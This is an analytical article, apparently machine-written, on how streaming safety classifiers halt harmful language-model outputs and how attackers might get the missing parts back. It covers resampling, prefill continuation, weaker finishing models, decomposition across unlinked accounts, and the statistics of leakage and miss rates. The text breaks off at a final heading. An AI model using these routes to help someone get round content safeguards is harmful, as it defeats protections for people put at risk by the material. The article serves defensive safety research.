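# Reassembling complete harmful content from cut-off language model outputs

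## How a response is halted and what the user keeps

Mid-response halting is a safeguard that some AI services apply to their language models, the systems behind chatbots. The service checks a response as the model produces it and stops the response if the check finds harm. Many services show users the text as it is produced, so the user has often read some of the response by the time it stops and is left with a truncated answer. Someone who wanted the whole answer can try to get the rest, and the safeguard's value depends considerably on how often that works.

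A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it knows, given the user's request and the text so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the response ends. The same request sent twice therefore normally gets two different responses, which can differ in more than wording. One opening can lead to harmful endings on some draws and harmless ones on others, so Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, had four models continue the same unfinished responses, four times each, and averaged the harm scores of the results. Each draw depends only on the text the model receives, whoever wrote it. If a user manages to place words at the start of the reply, the model computes the next token from them just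 as it would from its own words.

### Two kinds of halting

Sometimes the model halts the response itself, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. It may begin an answer and then switch to a refusal. The refusal is sampled like the rest of the text, so another sample might have continued the answer. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, call such training an unstable guardrail and point out that when it fails, the harmful text goes straight to the user.

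The other kind of stop comes from a streaming classifier, a separate detector that scores the response during generation and can cut it off regardless of what the model would have written next. Some of these detectors use only the text, while others use the numbers the model computes internally to produce each token. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's security lab, describes a small add-on of the second type that slows the service by less than 0.5%. The add-on runs inside the serving software but still counts as a separate detector, because it has its own training and output, and whether it fires does not depend on which token the model picks next. A flag does not have to end the response. The operator of *PGuard* (2026), another detector that uses the model's internal numbers, can choose to have flagged text reported, interrupted or steered elsewhere. When a live service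 does stop a response, it may attach a refusal code.

If a provider withholds the whole response until a detector has checked it, a halted response leaves the user no truncated answer, but users have to wait longer for every response. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a buffer to hold back each sentence until the detector has passed it, while the model writes the next one. In tests, the detector caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. When a response is halted, the user keeps the sentences that passed and never sees the one that failed. The truncated answer is shorter as a result, but it may still be useful if the earlier sentences were harmless only when read by themselves.

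### A halting rule worked through

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor (SCM) stops harmful responses that are shown to the user as they are generated. For each new token, SCM estimates the probability that the token contributes to a harmful response, given the request and the response up to and including that token. SCM is an exchange classifier because it reads both the request and the response. A token counts as harmful if its probability reaches a threshold, and generation ends when the number of harmful tokens reaches a preset number k.

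The largest version of SCM, with 7 billion parameters, uses a threshold of 0.7 and k = 4, so it stops a response at the fourth token that scores 0.7 or higher. These tokens do not have to be adjacent. If the first seven tokens score 0.1, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9, 0.75, 0.2 and 0.71, the second, fourth, fifth and seventh reach the threshold, and the response stops at the seventh. By design, the user receives the first k − 1 harmful tokens and any other tokens before the stop.

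A provider can lower k, but SCM then cuts off many harmless answers. As Li and colleagues raised k from 1 to 10, the share of flagged responses that were harmful rose from about 0.84 to about 0.98, while the share of harmful responses that SCM flagged fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. At k = 10, about one harmful answer in eleven therefore runs to its end. The system's miss rate is the probability that a harmful response is completed without being halted.

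To train SCM, the team built a dataset of 29,000 request-and-response pairs with a label on every word. A language model first marked the harmful sentences, then a grammar tool picked out the nouns, verbs and other content words in them, which were labelled harmful. The rule is crude, and Li and colleagues concede that it misses nuances of meaning, but training on partial text clearly helped. On unfinished responses, a 7-billion-parameter SCM let 97.7% of benign ones through, compared with 63% for an ordinary classifier of the same size trained on complete responses.

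SCM reaches a macro F1 above 0.95 after processing, on average, the first 18% of a response. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of real cases that get flagged, and macro F1 averages the scores for harmful and benign responses. The three sizes of SCM scored between 0.956 and 0.979, about as good as detectors that process the complete text.

The 18% average comes to about 75 words of a typical harmful response, since those in the dataset average about 415 words. Individual cases vary widely. SCM caught about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens and more than 80% within the first 30%. In the rest, somewhat under a fifth, the user had already received over 30% of the text, or more than 120 words of a typical response. In the worst case, SCM flags a response only at the very end, which the F1 score counts as a success although the user has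 the entire answer. Between 2% and 5% of harmful responses, depending on the size of the detector, were never flagged. The average may be a fair guide to what a single curious user keeps after a stop, but it underestimates what someone can collect by asking repeatedly and keeping the longest result.

The figures also may not carry over to other text. Li and colleagues tested SCM on a held-out part of their own dataset, where the 7-billion-parameter version scored an F1 of 97.2 on harmful responses. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, ran that version on three other collections of responses and got an average of 74.5 for the same class. They were promoting a rival detector, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than twenty points. They also had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses, and found that SCM tended to fire before it. They read this as a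 reaction to suspicious keywords. Stopping that early leaves a user seeking harmful content with little of value, but it may also cut off harmless answers that contain the same keywords.

### Stopping on a forecast

SCM's training helps it anticipate to some extent where a response is heading, but its rule still requires harmful tokens to accumulate. StreamGuard, Kavumba and colleagues' detector, instead predicts the expected harm of the finished response. Its target value for an unfinished response is the average harm score across all plausible continuations, where a judge scores each completed response between 0 and 1 and likelier continuations count for more. An opening that contains nothing objectionable can therefore get a high score if it nearly always leads to harmful content.

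Nobody can compute that average exactly, so Kavumba and colleagues estimated it from the sixteen sampled continuations per opening and trained StreamGuard to predict the estimate. In use, StreamGuard reads the text so far without sampling any continuations, produces one score per token, and treats the response as unsafe after two high scores in a row.

The comparison detector was Qwen3Guard-Stream, which is trained to find the point at which a response has already become unsafe. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), in nearly 86% of cases the detector's first flag falls inside the sentence that human annotators marked as unsafe. Both detectors had 8 billion parameters and processed the same 813 unsafe responses. A flag counted as "on time" if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence.

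| Outcome on 813 unsafe responses | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Fired on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Fired late | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never fired | 4.9% | 7.9% |

False alarms on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking responses were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. So StreamGuard is the better detector here, but the table gives little evidence that it stops responses earlier. StreamGuard was on time for 97.4% of the responses it caught, and Qwen3Guard-Stream for 97.6%. StreamGuard's whole gain comes from catching more unsafe responses. The measure is coarse and would not show a stop that came a few words sooner within the same sentence. A stop also counts as timely even if a complete unsafe sentence has reached the user. In 91% of the test responses, the first sentence was the unsafe one, so the test provides little evidence about long answers that turn harmful halfway through.

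Averaging over continuations also has a weakness. If most continuations of an opening are harmless, the opening gets a low score even when the response in progress is one of the harmful exceptions. When Kavumba and colleagues trained on the worst sampled continuation instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1% and misses fell to 3.8%, but false alarms rose to 6.8%.

In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) use forecasting to avoid stopping harmless responses. They argue that a detector that can't see the rest of the text blocks harmless answers that mention a sensitive word and passes harmful ones phrased innocently. In their system, when a first check flags a response, a second check predicts the rest of it, and generation stops only if the second check agrees. Adding this check cut wrongful blocking from 28.7% to 7.2% on average, while the success rate of attempts to get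 harmful answers rose slightly, from 12.0% to 12.5%. The model keeps generating while the second check runs, so users with harmless requests don't have to wait, but an answer that is cut off may be slightly longer.

Detectors are still getting faster. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) reports a new detector with a median detection delay of 5 tokens, compared with 7 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, on the same 813 responses and with false alarms limited to 5%. At that setting, the new detector caught 83.6% of the responses and Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 84.7%, well below the 92.1% Qwen3Guard-Stream caught in Kavumba and colleagues' test. The limit on false alarms probably explains part of the difference, and a miss rate is close to meaningless without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

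### Four routes to the missing part

All these measurements stop when the response ends, so they record how much text reached the user but not what a determined user can do next.

Resampling means sending the same request again in the hope that the system won't stop the new, randomly varied response. It requires only permission to make repeated queries. In prefix continuation, the user places text, called a prefill, at the start of the model's reply and has the model continue from it. This requires control over how the reply opens. A finishing model is a second model, usually weaker or less guarded, that completes what the first left unfinished. The user needs access to such a model, which could be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. Decomposition divides the task into separate requests that each look harmless. It takes many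 queries, sometimes spread over several accounts.

Decomposition may never cause a stop. The other three methods start from a response that the system has halted, though resampling can ignore the fragment and try for a complete answer. With decomposition, the user may collect only complete, permitted answers and join them afterwards. A better streaming classifier would not affect this user unless one of the pieces looked harmful by itself.

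Reassembly succeeds only if the assembled text is complete, correct, and better than what the attacker's other tools could have produced alone. A text is incomplete if it lacks a step that everything else depends on. Correctness is harder to establish, because the judges in the studies above score whether a text is harmful, and confident instructions can score just as high when they would not work. Pieces from different responses may also describe incompatible methods, and a weak finishing model may invent what is missing.

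The comparison with other tools is the easiest condition to forget. Suppose a finishing model answers 30 of 100 dangerous questions correctly without help, and 34 when it also gets the truncated answers. The truncated answers account for a net gain of four correct answers, because the attacker could already get 30 without the guarded model. Someone who reports only the second figure will wrongly conclude that halting failed 34 times. To measure how much the truncated answers helped, an experiment on reassembly therefore has to run the finishing model alone on the same questions, or give the attacker the same search engine and reference books without the truncated answers.

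## What theory says a stop can guarantee

A system that halts 99 of every 100 harmful responses almost completely protects against someone who asks once. Its protection against someone who keeps asking depends on how many attempts the provider allows and what each halted attempt reveals.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same miss rate m and that the attempts are independent, so one outcome does not change the odds of the next. The system halts a single attempt with probability 1 − m and halts all n attempts with probability (1 − m)^n. The chance that the user gets at least one complete response is therefore

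1 − (1 − m)^n.

In a hypothetical system with m = 1%, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. If the miss rate is cut to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts instead of 100 to reach 63%. Any miss rate above zero gives near-certain success if n is large enough. The formula counts only attempts on which the model writes something harmful, so if the model declines half the time, the attacker needs about twice as many.

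*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) reaches the same formula for conversations. If each turn is safe with probability p and the turns are independent, all k turns are safe with probability p^k. A better guarantee needs assumptions about how one turn affects the next.

The assumption that attempts are independent and share one miss rate is strong, and a provider that knows only its average miss rate can't check it. Suppose instead that one harmful request in ten has a miss rate of 10% and the other nine have a miss rate of zero. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts at each, the request with the 10% miss rate has almost certainly produced a complete answer and the other nine never will, so about 10% of requests succeed.

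Real systems probably fall between these cases. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for success rates that vary smoothly from request to request. It assumes that these rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β, and that repeated attempts at any one request are independent. When the number of attempts, n, is large, the share of requests that have not yet produced a harmful answer shrinks in proportion to n^(−α). A small α means that many requests have success rates close to zero, so extra attempts raise the share that succeed only slowly. The middle row below uses α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, which again gives an average success rate of 1%. All three systems are hypothetical.

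| How the 1% average arises | 5 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a miss rate of 1% | 4.9% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Miss rates vary smoothly, most of them near zero | 4.2% | 22% | 37% |
| One request in ten has 10%, the rest have zero | 4.1% | 10% | 10% |

The rows are nearly the same after five attempts but very different after a thousand. A published miss rate therefore predicts the result of a few attempts fairly well, but not the result of a thousand. Repeated trials on each request can improve the prediction. Using 100 trials per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 instead of 1.66.) They studied jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) rather than halted responses, and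 they warn that the fitted α and β hold only for the requests and system they came from.

Unequal miss rates protect the provider only if the attacker can't switch to a request with a higher miss rate. If the "one request in ten" is one of ten different harmful questions, an attacker who cares about only one of them has a 90% chance of getting nothing. If it is one of ten wordings of the same question, the attacker can try them all. Ten attempts at each wording make 100 in total, and the weak wording alone gives a 65% success rate, slightly more than in the independent case.

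The miss rate depends on what counts as a harmful answer. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the measured success rate of plain repetition fell from 100% to 50% under a stricter judge.

### Closing accounts

A provider can also limit n, for example by closing an account after the fifth halt. In the independent 1% example, every attempt either gets through or adds a halt, so the attacker has five attempts and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%, compared with 63% for a hundred attempts against the same classifier.

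Opening more accounts raises n again. Twenty accounts restore the hundred attempts and the 63% chance of success, and on average an attacker would need about twenty accounts for each complete response. Closing accounts therefore makes each complete response more expensive, by an amount that depends on what a new account costs and whether the provider can recognise a returning user.

Strict rules also affect honest users. If the classifier wrongly halts 0.5% of harmless responses, someone who receives 1,000 of them can expect five halts and has a better than even chance of losing the account. At a false-halt rate of 0.1%, that chance drops to about 0.4%. A provider that wants to close accounts quickly therefore needs a classifier with very few false alarms, but the earlier comparisons of detectors showed that fewer false alarms usually mean more misses.

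Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, analyze an attacker who uses decomposition and spreads the requests over accounts the provider can't link. The paper assumes a defender that sees all past requests, has unlimited computing power and knows exactly what each request would contribute to a harmful task. The defender lacks only the knowledge of who combines the answers.

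The basic argument compares two situations that look the same to the provider. Three accounts request three pieces of a task. Either one attacker controls all three accounts, or they belong to three strangers who each need one piece for their own reasons. The requests, their order and the accounts are identical, so any rule has to treat both cases alike. Classifier scores don't help, because the provider computes them from the same requests. A cross-query monitor, which judges several requests together, can stop the attacker in this example only by also blocking the strangers.

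The defender may still have a chance against an attacker who fixes the whole plan in advance and never retries. If attackers use fresh accounts while ordinary users request the same pieces from long-standing ones, the provider can be stricter with new accounts. This does not help when ordinary users also arrive through fresh accounts, because stricter rules then affect both groups equally. Once attackers can retry and learn from each block, the defender loses that chance even when only attackers use fresh accounts. Sun and colleagues prove that, for any fixed low limit on wrongful blocks, the attacker's chance of success approaches certainty as the number of retries grows.

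The theorem assumes the attacker can keep obtaining identities that the provider can't link to each other. Sun and colleagues therefore look for defences outside the requests, such as reliably linking identities, imposing a cost for each new one, or controlling how people use the answers.

### Collecting parts of an answer

So far a halted attempt has counted as a complete failure for the attacker, but with streaming it leaves a truncated answer. Imagine an answer with ten equally important parts, of which each halted attempt shows three. If the attacker always sees the first three, repetition adds nothing, and a thousand truncated answers are worth the same as one. If each attempt shows a random three, any given part stays hidden in one attempt with probability 0.7 and in all n attempts with probability 0.7^n. The expected number of unseen parts is

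10 × 0.7^n.

On average, the attacker is still missing 7 of the ten parts after one attempt, about 1.7 after five and about 0.3 after ten. After ten attempts, the attacker has about a 74% chance of having all ten parts, even though the system halted every response.

Streamed answers are usually closer to the first case. A model writes from the beginning, and a classifier that fires at the first harmful sentence will often cut different samples at a similar point. But the order of the material and the position of the stop can both vary. Suppose the parts always come in the same order and most stops leave three of them, but one stop in ten comes late and leaves six. After 20 attempts, the attacker has an 88% chance of having seen six parts, but the last four never appear. The latest stops can therefore matter more than the average one when an attacker resamples. All of this arithmetic also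 assumes that parts from different responses are compatible.

### Attackers who want knowledge

The ten-part answer is a simplification, because an attacker doesn't need any particular text. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on what the attacker ends up knowing. It distinguishes security adversaries from inferential adversaries.

A security adversary wants the model to produce a forbidden output. Each request has a set of forbidden replies, and the attacker scores 1 if the reply belongs to that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no request can score 1. Streaming classifiers fit this definition because they test whether a text is harmful. An inferential adversary wants the answer to a harmful question and doesn't care which replies supply it. A truncated answer with no forbidden sentences scores 0 for the security adversary but may still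 give the inferential adversary much of the answer.

Glukhov and colleagues measure the second kind of success as impermissible information leakage. For a question with one correct answer, let p_before be the probability that the attacker gave that answer before the queries, and p_after the probability afterwards. Then

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before).

Leakage is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. If the attacker's confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the leakage is 0.9 × log2(9), or about 2.85 bits. If it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, the ratio is still nine, but the leakage is only about 0.03 bits. Glukhov and colleagues multiply the logarithm by p_after because an attacker who is still almost certainly wrong has gained little that is dangerous. Leakage also depends on what the attacker already knew. If confidence rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the leakage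 is only about 0.15 bits, even though the attacker ends up as confident as in the first example.

When several answers would be harmful, the formula sums the same expression over them. The sum excludes harmless answers, so an attacker's becoming convinced of one adds nothing to the leakage.

Using the measure requires knowing which answers are harmful and how strongly the attacker believes each one. Both are available for multiple-choice questions when the attacker is a language model. Glukhov and colleagues used that setting for an experiment in which decomposition leaked more than a standard jailbreak did. But the answers that providers worry about most are long sets of instructions, and no one can yet compute the measure for these because no one can list every working version or assign each a probability.

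### A limit on leakage

Glukhov and colleagues propose limiting this quantity as a defence, and they call the limit information censorship. A system satisfies it for k queries and a limit ε if the expected leakage is at most ε for every choice of k queries and every set of starting beliefs in a specified collection that the attacker might hold. The expectation is an average over the replies the system might give, so a system can meet a low limit despite rare large leaks.

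The same measure applies to a system that halts its answers. Suppose a complete answer leaks 2.85 bits, the miss rate is 1%, and a halted attempt leaks nothing. The expected leakage per query is then about 0.03 bits, which looks tiny even though one query in a hundred gets the complete answer. If truncated answers also leak, as they normally do with streaming, they add to this figure and could easily account for most of the total.

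Leakage then builds up over queries. Glukhov and colleagues prove that k queries leak at most

k × ε + (a term for dependence between the replies).

The analysis assumes that the attacker can open a fresh conversation for each query, so the system judges each query without seeing the others. The extra term vanishes if the replies are deterministic, or if they are independent of each other once the correct answer is fixed. In the halting example, the theorem's upper bound for 100 independent attempts is then 2.85 bits, as much as the complete answer would leak. The actual expected leakage is only about 1.8 bits, because the attacker succeeds in 63% of cases and a second copy of the answer adds nothing.

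An example with a secret digit shows why the extra term matters. One reply contains a random digit r, and another contains the last digit of the sum of r and the secret. Neither reply leaks anything alone, so ε is zero. Together they reveal the secret, which gives 3.3 bits to someone who knew nothing about it. All of this leakage comes from the dependence between the replies. Real decomposition is rarely this simple, but a limit on each reply can miss information that exists only in the combination.

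The theorem also assumes a fixed set of k queries. As stated, it does not cover an attacker who reads each answer before choosing the next question. The attack that Glukhov and colleagues tested worked this way, in rounds.

*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) gives a reason to expect combined answers to become riskier as models improve. It assumes that successive models imitate a reference source more and more closely on permitted requests. In that case, the models inherit the risk that the source's answers would add up to something forbidden. The result has little bearing on tasks that even perfect answers to the permitted questions would leave incomplete.

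### The price in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that provably keeps expected leakage within the limit ε. For each query, it returns the model's answer with probability t and otherwise a safe text, such as an empty string. Let L be the largest expected leakage from any single query. The provider sets t to ε / L, or to 1 if ε is larger than L. An empty string leaks nothing and an answer leaks at most L on average, so the expected leakage is at most t × L, which is at most ε.

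If L is 2.85 bits and the provider accepts 0.285 bits per query, t is 0.1 and nine queries in ten get no answer. If the same 0.285 bits must cover 100 queries and the extra term is zero, t falls to 0.001. In the 2024 version of the paper, Glukhov and colleagues concede that the chance of getting an answer "can become quite low". If the safe text is worth nothing to honest users, usefulness falls in proportion to t, so at 0.001 the service loses 99.9% of its value on the topics where it uses the mechanism.

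The mechanism also requires a provider to know L, the worst case over every possible query and every attacker in the collection, which nobody knows how to calculate for a real model. It is best understood as proof that a guarantee is possible and an indication of what a provider must give up to get it.

This mechanism in effect chooses at random whether to withhold the answer, regardless of its content, so the attacker learns nothing from an empty string. A streaming classifier stops a response because of its content, which weakens any guarantee. Even if the provider withheld all the text, the attacker could still learn from which topics triggered a stop. The proof assumes that the safe text leaks nothing, and a harm-triggered stop may not meet that condition.

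Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the usefulness of any mechanism that satisfies the condition for a single query. They measure usefulness as the information an honest user gains about their own question. That gain is at most ε plus the sum of two quantities, minimized over all the harmful questions and attackers considered. The first is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if the answer to the harmful question were already known. The second is the information the reply gives the attacker about harmless answers.

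Suppose a locksmith's apprentice and a burglar both want to know how a certain lock opens. The answer to the burglar's question would also settle the apprentice's, so the first quantity is zero. Unless the reply pushes the burglar towards a harmless answer, the apprentice can learn at most ε, the same small amount that the provider tolerates for the burglar. The ceiling is much higher for a question about the history of locks, because the answer to the burglar's question would leave most of it unanswered. If the provider lists several harmful questions, the lowest ceiling applies, so adding a question to the list can lower the ceiling for honest users but never raise it.

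This limit applies best to people who want to learn a fact. It applies less well to someone who wants an email translated, since the value of a translation is hard to express as information about a question. A provider may well be able to protect a narrow area with a tolerable loss of usefulness. The theorem rules out having both strong protection and full usefulness only where honest and harmful questions have largely the same answers.

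### Bits per query

Another approach asks how many queries an attacker needs at the very least. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, call the thing that the attacker wants to find out T and everything that a reply shows Z. The mutual information I(Z;T) is the average number of bits that one reply reveals about T, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Their bound is that an attacker who wants to be wrong about T with probability at most e needs at least

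log2(1/e) / I(Z;T)

queries. For an error of 1%, the numerator is about 6.6 bits. If each reply reveals 0.1 bits, the attacker needs at least 67 queries, and if each reveals 0.01 bits, at least 665. The number of queries grows in inverse proportion to the leak, but only slowly with the accuracy that the attacker demands.

The general claim goes too far, however. Suppose T is a yes-or-no question with evenly balanced odds, and a single reply reveals it. Then I(Z;T) is one bit, and the formula demands seven queries for an error of 1% although one is enough. The step in the proof that introduces log2(1/e) doesn't follow. Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a sounder version for an attacker who wants to identify one text among K equally likely ones:

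((1 − e) × log2(K) − 1) / I(Z;T).

With a million possible texts, an error of 1% and 0.1 bits per reply, the attacker needs at least 188 queries. For an error of 1%, this version implies the simpler formula when K is above roughly 210. A long harmful answer easily meets that condition, so the simpler formula applies where halting matters most.

Both versions assume something about how the replies relate to each other. For the K-text version, Kaneko and Baldwin require the replies to be independent and identically distributed once T is fixed. Repeated samples of one request come close to this, but the two replies about the secret digit violate it. Each of those replies reveals nothing alone, so the bound would be infinite, yet two queries are enough. The bound is therefore more relevant to resampling than to decomposition, where the value may come from combining the replies.

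Even where the assumptions hold, the result is a lower bound on effort. No attacker can reach the stated accuracy with fewer queries than the bound, and an actual attacker may need many times more. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that an ideal attacker can come close to the bound for a yes-or-no target. That attacker knows exactly how likely each reply is under either answer and weighs the evidence perfectly after every query. A person judging which of a handful of truncated answers are right is in a much weaker position.

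Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments support this result. They tested attacks on seven models, with goals such as extracting a service's hidden instructions. When the attacks adapted to earlier replies, the number of queries needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the estimated leak. Fixed attacks needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. In the abstract, they say an attack takes about a thousand queries when the attacker sees only the answer, about a hundred when the attacker also sees the model's numerical scores for each token, and a few dozen when the attacker sees its full reasoning. None of these tests involved halted responses, so the figures don't show how many queries it takes to reassemble one.

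Halting lowers the leak because a truncated answer usually reveals less than a complete one. If a stop cuts the leak per reply from 1 bit to 0.1, the minimum in the million-text example rises from 19 queries to 188. This hinders an ideal attacker but not one who already needed 500 queries. Providers should also be careful with estimates of the leak, because Kaneko and Baldwin's methods tend to underestimate it, which makes the minimum number of queries look too high.

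### From "no guarantee" to "futile"

Any miss rate above zero leads to a complete answer given enough attempts, and small leaks add up. A provider that can't link accounts can't reliably limit the number of attempts or the total leakage. These results can make halting seem futile.

The theorems show that a rule applied to one response at a time gives no guarantee over many responses. They don't show that stopping is futile, because they leave out the time and money an attacker spends on the attempts. Stopping is futile only if that expense is small compared with both the value of the answer and the expense of getting it elsewhere. This is an empirical claim that will be true of only some attackers.

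Suppose that a new account costs five dollars and that the provider closes it after five halts. With a miss rate of 1%, a complete response costs the attacker about 100 dollars on average. With a miss rate of 0.01%, it costs about 10,000 dollars. Neither system offers a guarantee, because the attacker's chance of getting a complete response approaches certainty as attempts accumulate. The two systems would still stop different people, though someone acting on a whim would probably give up on either and a well-funded group might pay for both.

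An attacker may have to keep working after getting the first complete response, because it may be wrong. If half of the complete responses contain a serious error and the attacker can't tell which ones, collecting more helps only if the errors differ between responses. The formula counts the first complete response as a success, so it overstates what an attacker without expertise gains. Glukhov and colleagues' measure is better in this respect because it counts a gain only when the attacker becomes more confident in an answer that is actually harmful.

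Decomposition is the hardest case for a defender of halting, because an attacker who divides a task into pieces may never trigger a stop. If no stop is triggered, lowering the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% doesn't add to the attacker's work, which is dividing the task, checking the pieces and joining them.

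## Experiments on asking again and on continuing from a prefix

An attacker who resamples pays for every attempt, so the total cost depends mainly on the miss rate for the particular request. Very small miss rates are hard to measure directly. If a system misses one harmful response in 100,000, a test with 1,000 harmful responses has a 99% chance of finding no misses, so the provider can't distinguish this system from one that misses a hundred times less often.

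### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to find

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate such rates from small tests. For each request, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that a single response shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that has never visibly produced the behaviour can still have a higher elicitation probability than another, so even a test without failures gives some information about how close the model came to failing.

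Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as a test includes more requests. Suppose the highest probability is 1 in 10,000 among 100 requests and 1 in 100 among 1,000 requests. Ignoring the minus signs, the base-10 logarithms of these probabilities are 4 and 2, so the tenfold increase in requests halved the logarithm. If the pattern holds, the next tenfold increase halves it again to 1, a probability of 1 in 10, and the one after that to 0.5, about 1 in 3. The actual method plots the ten highest probabilities in the test on a scale where this pattern is a straight line, then fits a line to them and extends it.

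Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 differently worded requests for each. They used two Claude models from 2024 and the versions of both from before safety training. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or of a key word in it, because they could compute these from the model's token probabilities without generating responses. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast three quantities for much larger numbers of requests, up to 500,000 in one case. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The baseline fits a bell curve to the results of all the test requests, whereas the method uses only the ten highest.

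| Quantity forecast | Jones and colleagues' method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among all requests | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The method beats the baseline, but an error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. In the earlier example with five-dollar accounts, that is the difference between paying $100 and $5,000 for a complete response. The errors are also uneven. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 were more accurate, with 86% within a factor of ten.

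Underestimating is the dangerous error for a safeguard, because it makes the provider overconfident. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When they used the method to choose between two models for generating test attacks, its forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for forecasts further ahead.

They also ran a smaller and more realistic test, in which they sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in the response. The forecast of the highest probability was wrong by a factor of 1.5 on average. This is less impressive than it sounds because the probabilities were far from tiny, as the average error of 17 percentage points shows. A response can also contain the key word without being a complete or working set of instructions.

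### What the forecasts mean for rare misses

The method works for any behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't show. A provider could therefore count only harmful responses that get past the streaming classifier complete, and then forecast the miss rate of the worst request out of a million. Jones and colleagues didn't try this, and it would be considerably harder than what they did. The provider can't compute the chance of a miss from token probabilities, because the classifier's decision depends on the whole response, so it has to generate responses and count the misses. If the test finds no misses, the estimated probability is zero for every request, and there is no line to extend. Jones and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. For some substances, fewer than ten requests had produced a harmful response after 100 samples, so they increased the number of samples to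 500.

As in the earlier example with ten wordings, a low average miss rate can hide one weak wording. Suppose a harmful question has 100,000 wordings, of which 99,999 produce a complete answer once in a million attempts and one produces it 30% of the time. The average success rate is four in a million. Someone who tries every wording once has a 37% chance of getting at least one complete answer, mostly because of the weak wording. Someone who knows the weak wording has a 97% chance after ten attempts. The provider therefore needs an estimate of the worst wording's success rate, which the method gives, rather than a more precise average.

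Such an estimate holds only for requests of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source, and simulated attackers who didn't learn from earlier replies. They acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. An attacker who changes the wording after each halt will probably find the weak request sooner than someone who picks wordings at random.

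### Thousands of attempts at one request

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated each harmful request up to 7,200 times, with small random changes to its text, and recorded whether any response was harmful. The arithmetic is similar to that of resampling, although resampling keeps the request the same. They compared ordinary models with models given extra safety training. The training methods included recovery training, which teaches a model to refuse even after a harmful opening, and their own fail-closed training, which builds several independent ways of refusing into the model.

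If every request had the same success rate per attempt, the result after 1,200 attempts would determine the result after 7,200. The third column gives that calculation.

| Model | Requests that succeeded within 1,200 attempts | Expected within 7,200 if all requests were alike | Measured within 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.4% | over 99.9% | 98.0% |
| with recovery training | 40.7% | 96% | 58.0% |
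| with fail-closed training | 8.4% | 41% | 14.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 73.9% | over 99.9% | 82.0% |
| with recovery training | 7.8% | 39% | 12.0% |
| with fail-closed training | 7.5% | 37% | 12.0% |

In every row, the extra 6,000 attempts achieved much less than the simple formula predicts. A few requests succeeded early and most of the others kept failing, as Feng and colleagues' formula for unequal success rates describes. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker who wants the answer to one specific question less than the assumption of independent attempts suggests. The extra training also greatly reduced the number of requests that ever succeeded, but not to zero.

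Some of the recorded successes may be judging errors. If an automatic judge wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as harmful, about half of all requests will have at least one false success after 7,200 attempts. The judge here must have done better than that on most requests, because only 8% of requests had succeeded after 7,200 attempts against one of the other defences that Coalson and Hong tested. But the totals don't show how many of the successes were errors.

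Both experiments measured the models' outputs without a streaming classifier. Adding one would reduce the number of complete harmful responses, but it would not necessarily stop the attempts. The classifier would have no reason to halt a refusal, so if a model refused 7,000 times, a provider that closes accounts after five halts could leave the account open for nearly the whole series. To limit this kind of repetition, the provider would also have to count refusals or suspicious requests.

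### Why an opening makes refusal less likely

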